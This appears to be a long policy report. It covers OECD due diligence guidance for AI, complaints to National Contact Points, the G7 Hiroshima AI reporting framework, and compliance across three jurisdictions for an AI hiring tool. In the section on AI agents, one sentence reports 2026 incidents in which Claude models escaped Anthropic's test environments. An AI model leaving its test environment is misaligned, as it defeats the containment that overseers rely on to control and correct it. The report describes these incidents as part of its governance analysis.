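| 3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm | Agree a corrective action plan with a supplier or customer | A plan with deadlines and measures of progress |
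| 4. Track results | Carry out periodic internal or outside reviews | Review reports, including risks that earlier checks missed |
| 5. Communicate | Publish the main risks, how the company ranked them and what it did | A public report |
| 6. Provide or support a remedy | Take part in a complaints process for people who suffered harm | A file of complaints and their outcomes |

Companies should carry out the steps at the same time and repeat them, because AI systems and their uses change. They should also consult the people a system affects, including workers and trade unions, before taking major decisions. The OECD accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may have to reserve detailed consultation for high-risk uses.

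A company that cannot address all its risks at once should rank them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone. One of the OECD's examples is a biased system that leads a government to cancel financial aid to thousands of families. Another is a chatbot that advises a user to self-harm, which affects far fewer people but may cause irreversible harm.

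The OECD calls due diligence "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". A company can leave lesser risks for later if it has ranked its risks credibly and makes progress against deadlines. Because the company ranks its own risks, outsiders need to see its reasons to tell a sensible delay from neglect.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

What a company should do about a harm depends on how it is involved.

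A company causes a harm when its own activities produce it. In one of the OECD's scenarios, a developer trains a generative model on subscribers' private data without properly informing them, and the model then leaks the data in its answers. The developer should stop the harm, prevent it from recurring and provide a remedy.

A company contributes to a harm when its activities combine with someone else's to cause the harm, or when it makes causing the harm easier or more attractive for another company. The contribution has to be substantial. The OECD gives the example of a developer that sells software for monitoring workers' messages and moods. The buyer, which has reportedly paid a fine for union-busting, uses the software to identify and dismiss people it suspects of organising a union. The developer contributes because the intended use was likely to do harm, the product lacked safeguards,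 and the buyer's record made abuse more likely. The developer should end its part in the harm, provide a remedy for that part, and use its leverage (its ability to influence the buyer) to reduce the remaining risk.

The result changes if the developer provides the same software to a university for a productivity study, and the university uses it to monitor its own staff without their informed consent. The OECD concludes that the developer did not substantially facilitate this harm, because it had no reason to expect the harm from either the customer or the stated purpose. Whether a developer should provide a remedy may therefore depend on what it could have foreseen about its customer.

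A company is directly linked to a harm when a business partner causes the harm in connection with the company's products, services or operations. For example, a firm developing a skin-cancer detector might buy labelled images from a supplier whose workers are psychologically harmed by viewing graphic pictures. The firm does not have to compensate those workers itself, but it should press the supplier to improve conditions and provide a remedy. If the firm keeps buying and does nothing, it may over time be considered to contribute to the harm.

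### A bank with a biased credit model

Suppose a bank buys a credit model from a software vendor, which trained it on loan records from a data supplier. After a year, the bank discovers that the model rejects 30% of applicants from an ethnic minority but only 15% of other applicants with similar incomes and debts. Lenders had turned away many members of the minority, so the training records contained few loans to them and little evidence of how reliably they repay.

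| Company | Likely involvement | What it should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Causes the harm, or contributes to it with the vendor | Stop rejecting people on the basis of the model, test it and demand a correction | Reassess rejected applicants and compensate them for losses |
| Vendor | Contributes, if it should have found the bias | Correct the model and warn other customers | Pay for its part in the harm |
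| Data supplier | Directly linked, unless it concealed the gap | Document the gap and press the vendor to correct the model | Encourage the others to provide one |

The bank chose the model, decided how to use its scores and rejected the applicants, so it can hardly claim to be merely linked to the harm, even if the vendor built a biased model. It is less clear whether the bank caused the harm or contributed to it. Either way, it should stop the harm and provide a remedy, so the distinction mainly affects how the bank and the vendor divide the cost.

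The vendor's responsibility depends on what it did before the sale. The OECD lists credit scoring among potentially high-risk uses, and lenders have long known that past discrimination can distort loan records. A vendor that never compared rejection rates between groups would have contributed substantially to the harm. It would have a better defence if it had found the problem and warned the bank not to use the model for these applicants, and the bank had done so anyway.

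The data supplier is further from the decision, and incomplete records can be harmless in another product. The supplier would be more than linked to the harm if it knew the records were incomplete and still sold them as representative of all borrowers.

A remedy should, as far as possible, put people in the position they would have been in without the harm. The bank has the applicants' details, so it should contact them, reassess them by a fairer method and offer loans on the original terms to those who qualify. It could pay the difference to anyone who borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. If an applicant lost the chance to buy a particular house, compensation would only partly make up for it.

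The bank should immediately stop using the model to reject people, but it does not have to end its contract with the vendor yet. The OECD treats ending a relationship as a last resort, for when attempts to reduce the harm have failed, reducing it is not feasible, or the harm is severe enough to justify leaving. The bank could first give the vendor a month to share its test results and three months to correct the model. If the vendor missed those deadlines or refused to let anyone test the model, the bank would have good grounds to end the contract.

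A small bank may have too little leverage to get a response from the vendor. It could approach the vendor together with other customers, after checking that competition law allows this. If the bank has no alternative supplier, the OECD advises it to record the problem, keep monitoring the vendor and reconsider its decision later. That advice suits a company that depends on one of the few developers of general-purpose models. A bank has a weaker excuse for staying with the vendor, because it can go back to a simpler model or have its staff assess applications.

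The bank would be in a stronger position if its contract had required the vendor to provide test results for different groups of borrowers and promptly report any bias it discovered, and had allowed the bank to leave if the vendor did not correct that bias.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer from the bank could complain to a National Contact Point (NCP), a government body that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies. A binding OECD Decision requires governments that adhere to the Guidelines to set one up, and 52 countries now have one. An NCP can consider a company's conduct anywhere in the world if the company operates in or from the NCP's country.

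The Recommendation on AI has no complaints procedure. NCPs partly fill this gap, but only for complaints about companies. If a welfare agency stopped someone's payments because of an AI score, that person could not complain to an NCP about the agency, but might be able to complain about the firm that supplied the system. A government can also accept the AI principles without having an NCP. Singapore has done this, so a complaint about a Singaporean company has to go to an NCP in another country where the company operates.

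The NCP first decides whether a complaint merits further examination. If so, it offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines. It cannot impose fines or award damages. According to the Ireland NCP's *Final Statement* on a complaint against the shopping platform Temu, NCPs are not judicial bodies and cannot directly compel anyone to take part.

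In April 2021, an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch National Contact Point (NCP) about pay and safety at Uber and the way the company blocked drivers' accounts. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation, and the NCP published its findings in May 2025, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026). The NCP found that Uber's practices for deactivating drivers did not meet the Guidelines' requirements on transparency, non-discrimination and complaints, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias. It also criticised Uber's due diligence on drivers' earnings and its failure to involve drivers sufficiently in decisions.

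The Uber findings show that the Guidelines can apply to an algorithm that manages people, and the NCP made those findings without the company's agreement. But the drivers waited four years for the recommendations, which Uber had no legal duty to follow.

The Swiss NCP handled a complaint against the bank UBS over an index fund that held shares in Hikvision, a Chinese surveillance technology company. The campaign group that complained said Hikvision's equipment helped the authorities monitor Uyghurs. The Swiss NCP's *Final Statement* (2021) records that UBS agreed to keep talking to the group and to raise human rights in index funds with the rest of the industry. UBS did not agree to add clauses that would let it leave such investments. The group had already got part of what it wanted in January 2021, before the voluntary mediation began, when the fund dropped Hikvision because the index provider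 had removed the company after a binding US executive order.

The Swiss NCP did not find that UBS had breached the Guidelines. BankTrack's *Complaint proceedings against UBS discontinued* reports that the campaigners then called on the NCP to formally record breaches.

Other complaints have taken years without a published result. In December 2021, 16 Rohingya complained to the Irish NCP that Facebook had failed to carry out due diligence in Myanmar, where the military and others used the platform to incite violence in 2017. They wanted the company to fund education in a refugee camp in Bangladesh. OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, reports that the complaint moved to the American NCP in June 2022. The OECD's database entry for the case, *An NGO & a social media company*, still listed it as in progress in November 2024.

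NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, and individuals made 71% of them. Among the cases that closed that year, NCPs had accepted 39% of the 28 from individuals and 86% of the 14 from non-governmental organisations. These numbers are small, and organisations may choose stronger cases, but a rejected loan applicant would probably still do better with help from a consumer or civil rights group.

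### Objections from civil society and the case made to business

OECD Watch spent two years pressing for stronger guidance and was disappointed by the result. It mainly objects that the OECD left out many known harms to people and the environment and gave no examples of how they arise. It also wanted a clear warning about repressive governments that use AI. OECD Watch still considers the guidance useful because the document applies the six steps to AI, covers points that many parallel laws and standards miss, and stresses consulting affected people at every step.

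The OECD left out a full list of risks so that the guidance would not go out of date. That concern is reasonable, but without a list, each company must do most of the work of identifying risks itself, and a small firm with no human rights specialist may not know which ones to look for. The OECD could have put a list in an annex and updated it. It did plan an online tool for mid-2026 to help companies understand AI risks, according to *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), a notice from Australia's NCP (AusNCP).

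*Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written by Linis-Dinco for a foundation that works in Southeast Asia, is harsher. It rejects treating human rights violations as risks to manage. It also criticises the OECD for excluding the mining of minerals for chips and for ignoring poorly paid data labellers in countries such as the Philippines. The OECD covers minerals in separate guidance, so a company has to use two documents to cover its whole supply chain. The complaint about data labellers is overstated because, although the OECD names no country, its main example of a direct link to harm involves workers who label images for a skin-cancer detector.

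Linis-Dinco is more persuasive about the wording on repressive states. Where companies cannot respect human rights, the OECD only advises them to "consider" staying out or withdrawing. A company could consider this, decide to stay and still claim to have followed the advice.

The OECD argues that due diligence gives companies a commercial advantage because trustworthy companies attract customers and investors more easily, and because dealing with harm early is cheaper than redesigning a system for each new market. This is plausible for a vendor whose customers already ask about AI risks, but the OECD gives no figures for what due diligence costs or earns. Some harmful practices are profitable, and a company that gives them up may lose money to a less careful competitor.

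Business at OECD, the organisation's business advisory body, commented on the guidance before publication, as did trade unions and civil society groups. The final text accommodates several common business concerns. Companies can protect trade secrets and should not face unreasonable costs when they disclose information, and small firms can do less than large ones. In the Swiss case, UBS raised another concern, that one bank could achieve little alone and the whole industry had to act. The campaigners thought UBS was shifting responsibility onto others. The OECD encourages joint action but states that one company should not shift its responsibility to another, which supports the campaigners' view.

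### Laws that require due diligence

Some national laws already make this kind of due diligence compulsory. Norway's Transparency Act, in force since 2022, requires larger companies to carry out due diligence on human rights and working conditions in accordance with the OECD Guidelines and to publish an account of it each year. Anyone can ask these companies in writing how they deal with a particular harm. A customer could, for example, ask a Norwegian company about the people who labelled the data for its AI. A regulator could consult the 2026 guidance to decide what adequate due diligence on AI involves, although the Act does not mention the guidance.

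Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan." Courts can order a company to comply, and people harmed by its failure to do so can sue for damages.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires steps similar to those in the OECD's guidance, from company policies to remedy, but EU legislators have cut it back. As adopted in 2024, it was to apply in stages to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €450 million. Amendments that legislators agreed in December 2025 and adopted in February 2026 limit it to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, and to foreign companies with a turnover above €1.5 billion in the EU. Member states have until July 2028 to put it into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Regulators will be able to fine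 companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, but the legislators removed the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue.

The 2024 version would eventually have covered a bank with 3,000 employees and a turnover of €1 billion, but the amended version does not. The bank must still comply with discrimination law and the AI Act. The OECD warns companies not to treat its guidance as a blueprint for complying with due-diligence laws, because each law has its own scope and requirements.

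## Public reporting under the Hiroshima code of conduct

The G7 issued the voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023 for organisations developing advanced AI. The OECD invites these organisations to report publicly on how they follow the code, but does not check whether the reports are accurate. By the end of November 2026, it had published 60 reports from 44 organisations, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

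### From the G7's code to the OECD's questionnaire

The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the spread of generative AI. They issued the code of conduct on 30 October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the civil society group CAIDP, summarises the code's eleven actions, which include identifying risks, watching for vulnerabilities after release, marking AI-generated content and developing technical standards.

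The code is separate from the OECD AI Principles, and a government can accept the principles without endorsing the code. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final version opened on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

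The first version had 39 questions in seven sections.

| Section | Questions | One thing it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased models |
| Transparency about AI systems | 5 | Whether it publishes test results and limitations |
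| Governance and incidents | 8 | Whether it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Identifying AI-generated content | 2 | Whether it uses labels or watermarks |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | What it spends effort on, such as fairness or security |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports education about AI |

Each section of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* corresponds to one or more of the code's actions. Technical standards come up in five sections, and one section is devoted to using AI to address global challenges. Almost all the questions were open-ended, with no limit on answer length.

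An organisation can take part if it is based in an OECD country, in a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or in another Adherent. This excludes developers based in China, such as Zhipu AI, although Zhipu could sign the Seoul commitments. The word "advanced" excludes hardly any organisations, because the OECD's definition of an advanced AI system for this purpose is much the same as its definition of any AI system. For example, a preparatory school in South Korea has reported twice.

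### Who has reported

Thirteen companies promised to take part at the launch of the reporting framework, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. Twelve of them were among the 19 organisations in the first publication, which the OECD announced in April 2025 in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Amazon followed in October, and by the end of the year the total was 25 reports. The OECD's September 2025 analysis covered 20 reports. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page puts the number at 25, but five of those reports came out after the analysis.

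In May 2026, more than 50 organisations pledged to report under version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and the OECD (2026) named 55 of them. At the end of November, the OECD listed 35 published reports under version 2.0, but only 20 came from organisations named in May. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but not yet reported. Anthropic, NTT and Hitachi had reported, although they were not among those named in May. Meta, Nvidia and xAI had not reported under either version.

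The pledges had no binding deadline, so the missing organisations may still report. The OECD has moved the cut-off for submissions to its next full review from 1 September 2026 to 15 January 2027. That review is not out yet, but the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* and a second blog post give early findings from the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

Participation seems to depend partly on which government is promoting it. Japan started the process, and Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 25 reports in 2025, while French organisations submitted none. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and hosted the launch of version 2.0, and French organisations submitted ten of the 35 new reports.

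### What the first reports contained

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, a 2025 OECD analysis by Perset and Fialho Esposito, found that organisations generally combined measurements with expert judgement when they assessed risks. Many used red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and some used AI tools to help. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, which many had promised to do in Seoul. The main findings also appear in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*.

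*Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (MLex, 2025) reports that large technology firms had more advanced methods for assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks. A narrower assessment is not necessarily worse, since a firm that sells a single product to hospitals, for example, has good reason to study that product's errors first.

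Companies with consumer products tended to publish model cards or similar documents, while those selling to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. A hospital that buys AI software might therefore know a good deal about it, but its patients could not read the contract. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI. Watermarks and other technical ways of tracing AI-generated content were much rarer, and mainly larger firms were trying them.

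For *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026), Bogen, Kerry and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. They found further differences between types of firm. Telecoms operators and IT services firms fitted AI into their existing committees and legal reviews but wrote little about the risks of frontier models. Smaller developers often described their testing in detail and their governance only briefly. Some companies that build foundation models, on which others base their products, described their policies at length but were vague about how those policies worked in practice.

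### Two answers to one question

The first version asked organisations to describe the tests they use to decide whether a system is ready to leave development. Two leading developers gave very different answers in April 2025.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers one question with a single sentence referring the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub. Seven of its eight answers on identifying risk are similar references, and the eighth is "yes". The linked pages may be detailed, but Anthropic can rewrite them at any time, so the report is a poor record of what the company was doing in April 2025.

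OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes outside testing of its models. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. They had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names organisations that tested OpenAI's models, including METR, Apollo and the British and American safety institutes.

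OpenAI's answer shows who did the testing and roughly how much effort went into it. It does not state what the testers found, which result would have delayed the launch, or what OpenAI changed afterwards. Readers have to look for that in the linked technical documents. The number of languages is also easy to over-interpret, since 45 languages among 100 people could mean that many languages had only one or two testers.

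SaferAI scored the two companies' safety frameworks almost equally later that year, so these answers are not good evidence that OpenAI manages risk better. A company may submit a short report because it has published the information elsewhere.

### What version 2.0 changed

Organisations had complained that they did not know whether to report on a particular model or the whole company, or whether to answer as a developer or a deployer. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 reports described company-wide practices, one focused on specific models, and ten covered both. TELUS Digital marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

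Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, distinguishes between model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. A retailer that uses a bought-in chatbot, for example, has little to say about training data. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and see what each one means by it. Organisations can also refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them, which should help small firms.

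The new version also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence and can use other software. Of the 31 organisations in the early findings, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks agents pose. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to.

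The low number is a concern because the harm an agent can do depends on its access as much as on its model. A wrong answer in a chat window may do little harm, but the same error could cost a company money if the model can make payments. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models got out of Anthropic's test environments were partly failures of the environment around the model. Small firms can do this kind of assessment too. One very small company checks what each AI tool can connect to and what it could do "without human action".

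### Is a report evidence of practice?

The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. A company's appearance on the OECD website does not mean that the OECD certifies its compliance with the code or endorses its practices or products. Under the first version, organisations had to confirm that their information was accurate to the best of their knowledge, but the questionnaire mentioned no penalty for inaccurate answers.

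A company's report is direct evidence only of what the company says about itself. How much more it proves depends on how easily outsiders can check each answer. OpenAI named its outside testers, so a journalist could ask one of them, METR, whether it had tested the model. Anthropic wrote that it publishes a model card or an addendum with every release, and anyone can compare that claim with its list of releases. Outsiders cannot easily check a company's statement that it takes security seriously or has a process for escalating risks.

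Most answers were hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that companies rarely gave figures such as error rates, and that most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. A company that writes that it "uses" red-teaming might test every model for months or might have tried the method once.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two suppliers of software that summarises patient records. Both tick a box to say that they monitor their systems after release. One adds that it reviews a sample of summaries every week and tells customers about serious errors within two days. The hospital still can't be sure the supplier does this, but it can write the weekly review and the two-day limit into the contract and ask to see the supplier's records. The other supplier's tick gives the hospital nothing specific to put in a contract, though the hospital can ask how that supplier monitors its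 system.

California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk makes no exception for voluntary reports. This gives frontier developers reason to be accurate but also vague in those reports.

### Criticisms and the OECD's response

The reports in the first round ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, Hersey (2025) attributed the variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which uses tick boxes, should make comparison easier, but a company with a weak process can tick the same box as one with a strong process.

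Few people know the framework well. About half of the respondents to Bogen and colleagues' survey had heard of it but did not know it in detail, and people who answer a survey about AI reporting probably know more than most. The OECD has tried to widen participation by simplifying the questionnaire for small firms and collecting pledges. It also recognises participants under a HAIP brand, much as some of them had suggested.

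Organisations also have weak incentives to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework reported in the first round. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could favour organisations with good reports when awarding contracts or funding. They also want organisations to state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who the auditor was and what the auditor found. The OECD's summary of the changes in version 2.0 does not mention audits.

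Scoring the reports would strengthen the incentive, but participants strongly objected when researchers presented a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025. They argued that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. The argument has some merit, because a company that admits to a gap could score below one that hides it. But the objection came largely from organisations that would have been scored, and a careful company gains little over a careless one if their reports are never compared. Scoring only the answers that an auditor had confirmed would solve much of the problem, but it would also lead to fewer reports.

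CAIDP welcomed the reports as a step towards accountability but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give people the legal clarity needed to protect human rights. Version 2.0 does not address this criticism, and the OECD could not do so by rewriting a questionnaire, because only legislators can make reporting compulsory.

### Why companies take part

The OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations about why they reported. Some wanted to show governments that they followed international norms or were ready for future regulation. Others wrote for business customers, the public or their own staff. Many thought preparing the report was as useful as publishing it, because legal, technical and management teams had to agree on terms and on who was responsible for what.

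This benefit is plausible, and the OECD's analysis found it too. But the interviewees had all chosen to report, and organisations that decided against reporting might have judged the work differently. There is also little public evidence that reporting wins customers. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that reporting has commercial benefits, but Salesforce helped develop version 2.0 and sells AI agents to businesses.

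A report can also serve as part of the public communication that the OECD's due diligence guidance recommends, and companies can reuse work they have done for regulators. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice and found that 80% of the questions relate to something the EU rules cover. Of those, 58% match the EU requirements at least partly, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A developer that has already prepared its evidence for the EU can therefore report with fairly little extra work, while a small firm with no EU obligations would have to write most of its answers from scratch.

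## Interoperability: one compliance programme for several countries

A multinational can run one compliance programme for several countries if it builds a common core of controls and adds what each country's law requires. Rules are interoperable when one set of company practices satisfies several of them, even if the rules differ.

A manufacturer might use one AI tool, bought from a software vendor, to recruit in Germany, Korea and Colorado. The tool reads CVs, scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A recruiter looks at the ranking and decides whom to interview. In all three places, the company needs to know what the tool does, assess its risks, have people oversee it, tell applicants about it, handle complaints and keep records.

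### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The OECD AI Principles are too general for a personnel department to work from. Many companies turn to two more detailed documents, both voluntary.

NIST, the American standards agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and assigns responsibilities. Under Map, it records a system's purpose, setting and possible effects on people. Under Measure, it tests for those effects, and under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first and how. For the hiring tool, the company might record that the software could mark down people with career breaks. The company might then compare their scores with other applicants' and stop using the ranking if the gap is large.

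ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation directs its use of AI. Its main clauses cover the stages from planning to improvement, and an annex lists controls on subjects such as data, impact assessment and logging. An independent body can audit a company against the standard and certify it, whereas NIST does not certify companies. The certificate shows that the auditor found a working management system, but not that a particular hiring tool is fair.

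### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. NIST has published one that links its characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as fairness and explainability, to the OECD principles. The OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance includes six more, one for each step of the process. The first covers 18 frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, Korea's AI Basic Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

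The OECD matches whole steps, so it takes some judgement to match individual controls. For the hiring tool, the main links are as follows.

| Control | OECD principle | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory | 1.5 Accountability | Govern 1 | Clause 4, context |
| Risk assessment | 1.5 Accountability | Map 1–5 | Clauses 6.1 and 8, Annex A.5 |
| Human oversight | 1.2 Human rights; 1.4 Safety | Map 3, Manage 2 | Annex A.9, use of AI |
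| Notice to applicants | 1.3 Transparency | Manage 4 | Clause 7.4, Annex A.8 |
| Complaint route | 1.3 Transparency | Measure 3 | Annex A.8 |
| Records | 1.5 Accountability | Measure 1 and 4 | Annex A.6.2, monitoring and logs |

A compliance officer can use these links to find related provisions quickly, but the OECD warns that its tables are "not an equivalency framework". A company that meets one provision in a table row has not necessarily met the others in that row.

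The tables also have gaps that matter for an employer. Most of the AI Act articles in them cover the vendor's duties, such as managing risk and giving customers instructions. They omit Article 26, which contains most of the duties of an organisation that uses a high-risk system. The OECD does list Article 55, but that applies only to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The OECD lists no American state law, so the company would find nothing about Colorado.

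The table on remedies includes only seven of the 18 frameworks, and leaves out the AI Act, Korea's Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. This slightly overstates the gap, because the NIST framework does call for ways to appeal against a system's output. But none of the four explains how to remedy the harm to an applicant who lost a job because of a bad score, so the company has to design that part of its programme largely itself.

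### The hiring tool in three legal systems

The EU had planned to apply its rules for high-risk hiring tools from 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Data-protection and employment law already apply to the tool in Germany. Korea's Act has applied since January 2026, although its grace period for fines continues.

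The duties under Colorado's law start on 1 January 2027. Staney (2026), a recruiter writing for other recruiters, explains in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Those rules were not yet final in early December. A court order in xAI's challenge to the law also prevents the attorney general from enforcing it until two weeks after the judge's ruling.

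| Control | Germany | Korea | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| System inventory | No general duty for private employers | Operators must check whether a system is high-impact | No express duty |
| Risk assessment | Vendor must manage risks; employer usually needs a data-protection assessment | Operators must manage risks and should try to assess effects on basic rights | No annual impact assessment |
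| Human oversight | Employer must assign competent people with authority | Operators must arrange human supervision | Rejected applicants can ask for human review |
| Notice | Employer must tell applicants and workers' representatives | Operators must give advance notice | Notice beforehand, explanation within 30 days of a rejection |
| Complaint route | Data-protection authority and courts | Right to an explanation of fully automated decisions | Correction of wrong data and reconsideration |
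| Records | Employer must keep the tool's logs for at least six months | Operators must document their safety measures | Three years |

The German duties on oversight, notice to applicants and logs come from the AI Act, so they start in December 2027.

**Inventory.** The company can describe the tool once for all three jurisdictions: its name, version, vendor, purpose, input and users, and the legal definitions it meets. It should also record its legal role in each jurisdiction. In the EU and Colorado, the company is a "deployer" and the vendor has separate duties. Korea's main duties apply to "operators", which develop AI or provide products and services that use it. An employer that only uses a tool for its own recruitment can argue that it is not an operator. The company should ask the vendor to confirm in writing which Korean duties the vendor will carry out.

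For its risk assessment, the company can use the same test in every country. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the ranking shortlists 40 men (20%) and 24 women (12%). Women are then shortlisted at 0.6 times the rate of men. American employers have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. The figure does not prove discrimination, since the two groups may have different qualifications, but the company should find out which factors produced it.

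Colorado does not require this test. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators dropped the 2024 Act's annual impact assessments and general duty of care. The company still has good reason to test the tool there because, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, developers and deployers may both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws.

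**Human oversight.** Colorado's new rules call for evidence that a recruiter makes the final decision. If a tool scores or ranks an applicant and the employer sees the result before or while deciding, the rules presume that the result influenced the decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* found that a similar presumption in the August draft covered most screening and CV-ranking software.

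The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter independently analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The law then does not apply to the tool for that decision. The rules give the example of a manager who reviews work samples and interviews each candidate as well as looking at the scores. The employer cannot rebut the presumption if the manager hires the top name on the list without looking at anything else.

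EU law contains a similar idea. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hiring score, even if a recruiter formally makes the choice.

The common control should therefore be a real review. Recruiters could read each application, write down a reason for their decision and be free to depart from the ranking, while the company records how often they do. They also need enough time. A recruiter with two hours for 400 applications has 18 seconds for each, which is too short for a credible review, whatever the written policy says. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, cannot remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they reached a decision.

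**Notice and complaints.** The company could use a sentence in the job advertisement to tell applicants in all three places that software scores and ranks their applications and that a recruiter decides whom to interview. Colorado also sets deadlines. If the company rejects someone on 1 March 2027, it must explain the tool's role by 31 March. If the applicant asks for more information and a human review on 5 April, the company must confirm the review by 15 April, provide the information by 20 April and finish the review by 20 May. AI "may not assist" in that review, so the company needs staff who can reassess an application without the tool.

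If it were willing to pay for it, the company could use one complaint form everywhere and apply Colorado's 45-day limit to all reviews. German and Korean applicants would then get a faster and clearer procedure than their countries' AI laws require.

A single global rule on how long to keep records could break the law. Colorado requires deployers to keep for at least three years the records needed to show compliance, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). EU data-protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, and German employers commonly delete unsuccessful applications after about six months. If the company kept every application for three years, it would have trouble justifying this in Germany. It could instead keep test results and software version details for the longest period any jurisdiction requires, and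 set separate deletion dates for applicants' personal data in each country.

### What does not carry over

**Risk classes.** A tool in the strictest risk category in one place may not be in the strictest category elsewhere. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the EU does not class every AI system used in employment as high-risk. A tool that ranks applicants will normally be high-risk, while one that only schedules interviews will not. Korea's test is whether a system is "high-impact", and Colorado's is whether it materially influences a decision.

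American states also differ from one another. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different". CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, says a tool must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making to be covered in California, while in Colorado it only has to be more than a trivial factor. A company whose recruiters use a tool's score as one factor among several could have duties in Colorado but none under California's rules.

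**Conformity assessment and registration.** Before selling a high-risk hiring tool in the EU, the vendor must check it against the AI Act's requirements, sign a declaration and register it in an EU database. Neither Korea's Act nor Colorado's law requires an equivalent step, so paperwork prepared for them will not be enough for Germany.

If the company built the tool, it would have these duties itself. Colorado might be more lenient. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) did not count a firm as a developer if it made a tool only for internal use, although the firm would still have had a deployer's duties. Legislators later amended the bill, so the company should check whether the final text keeps this exception.

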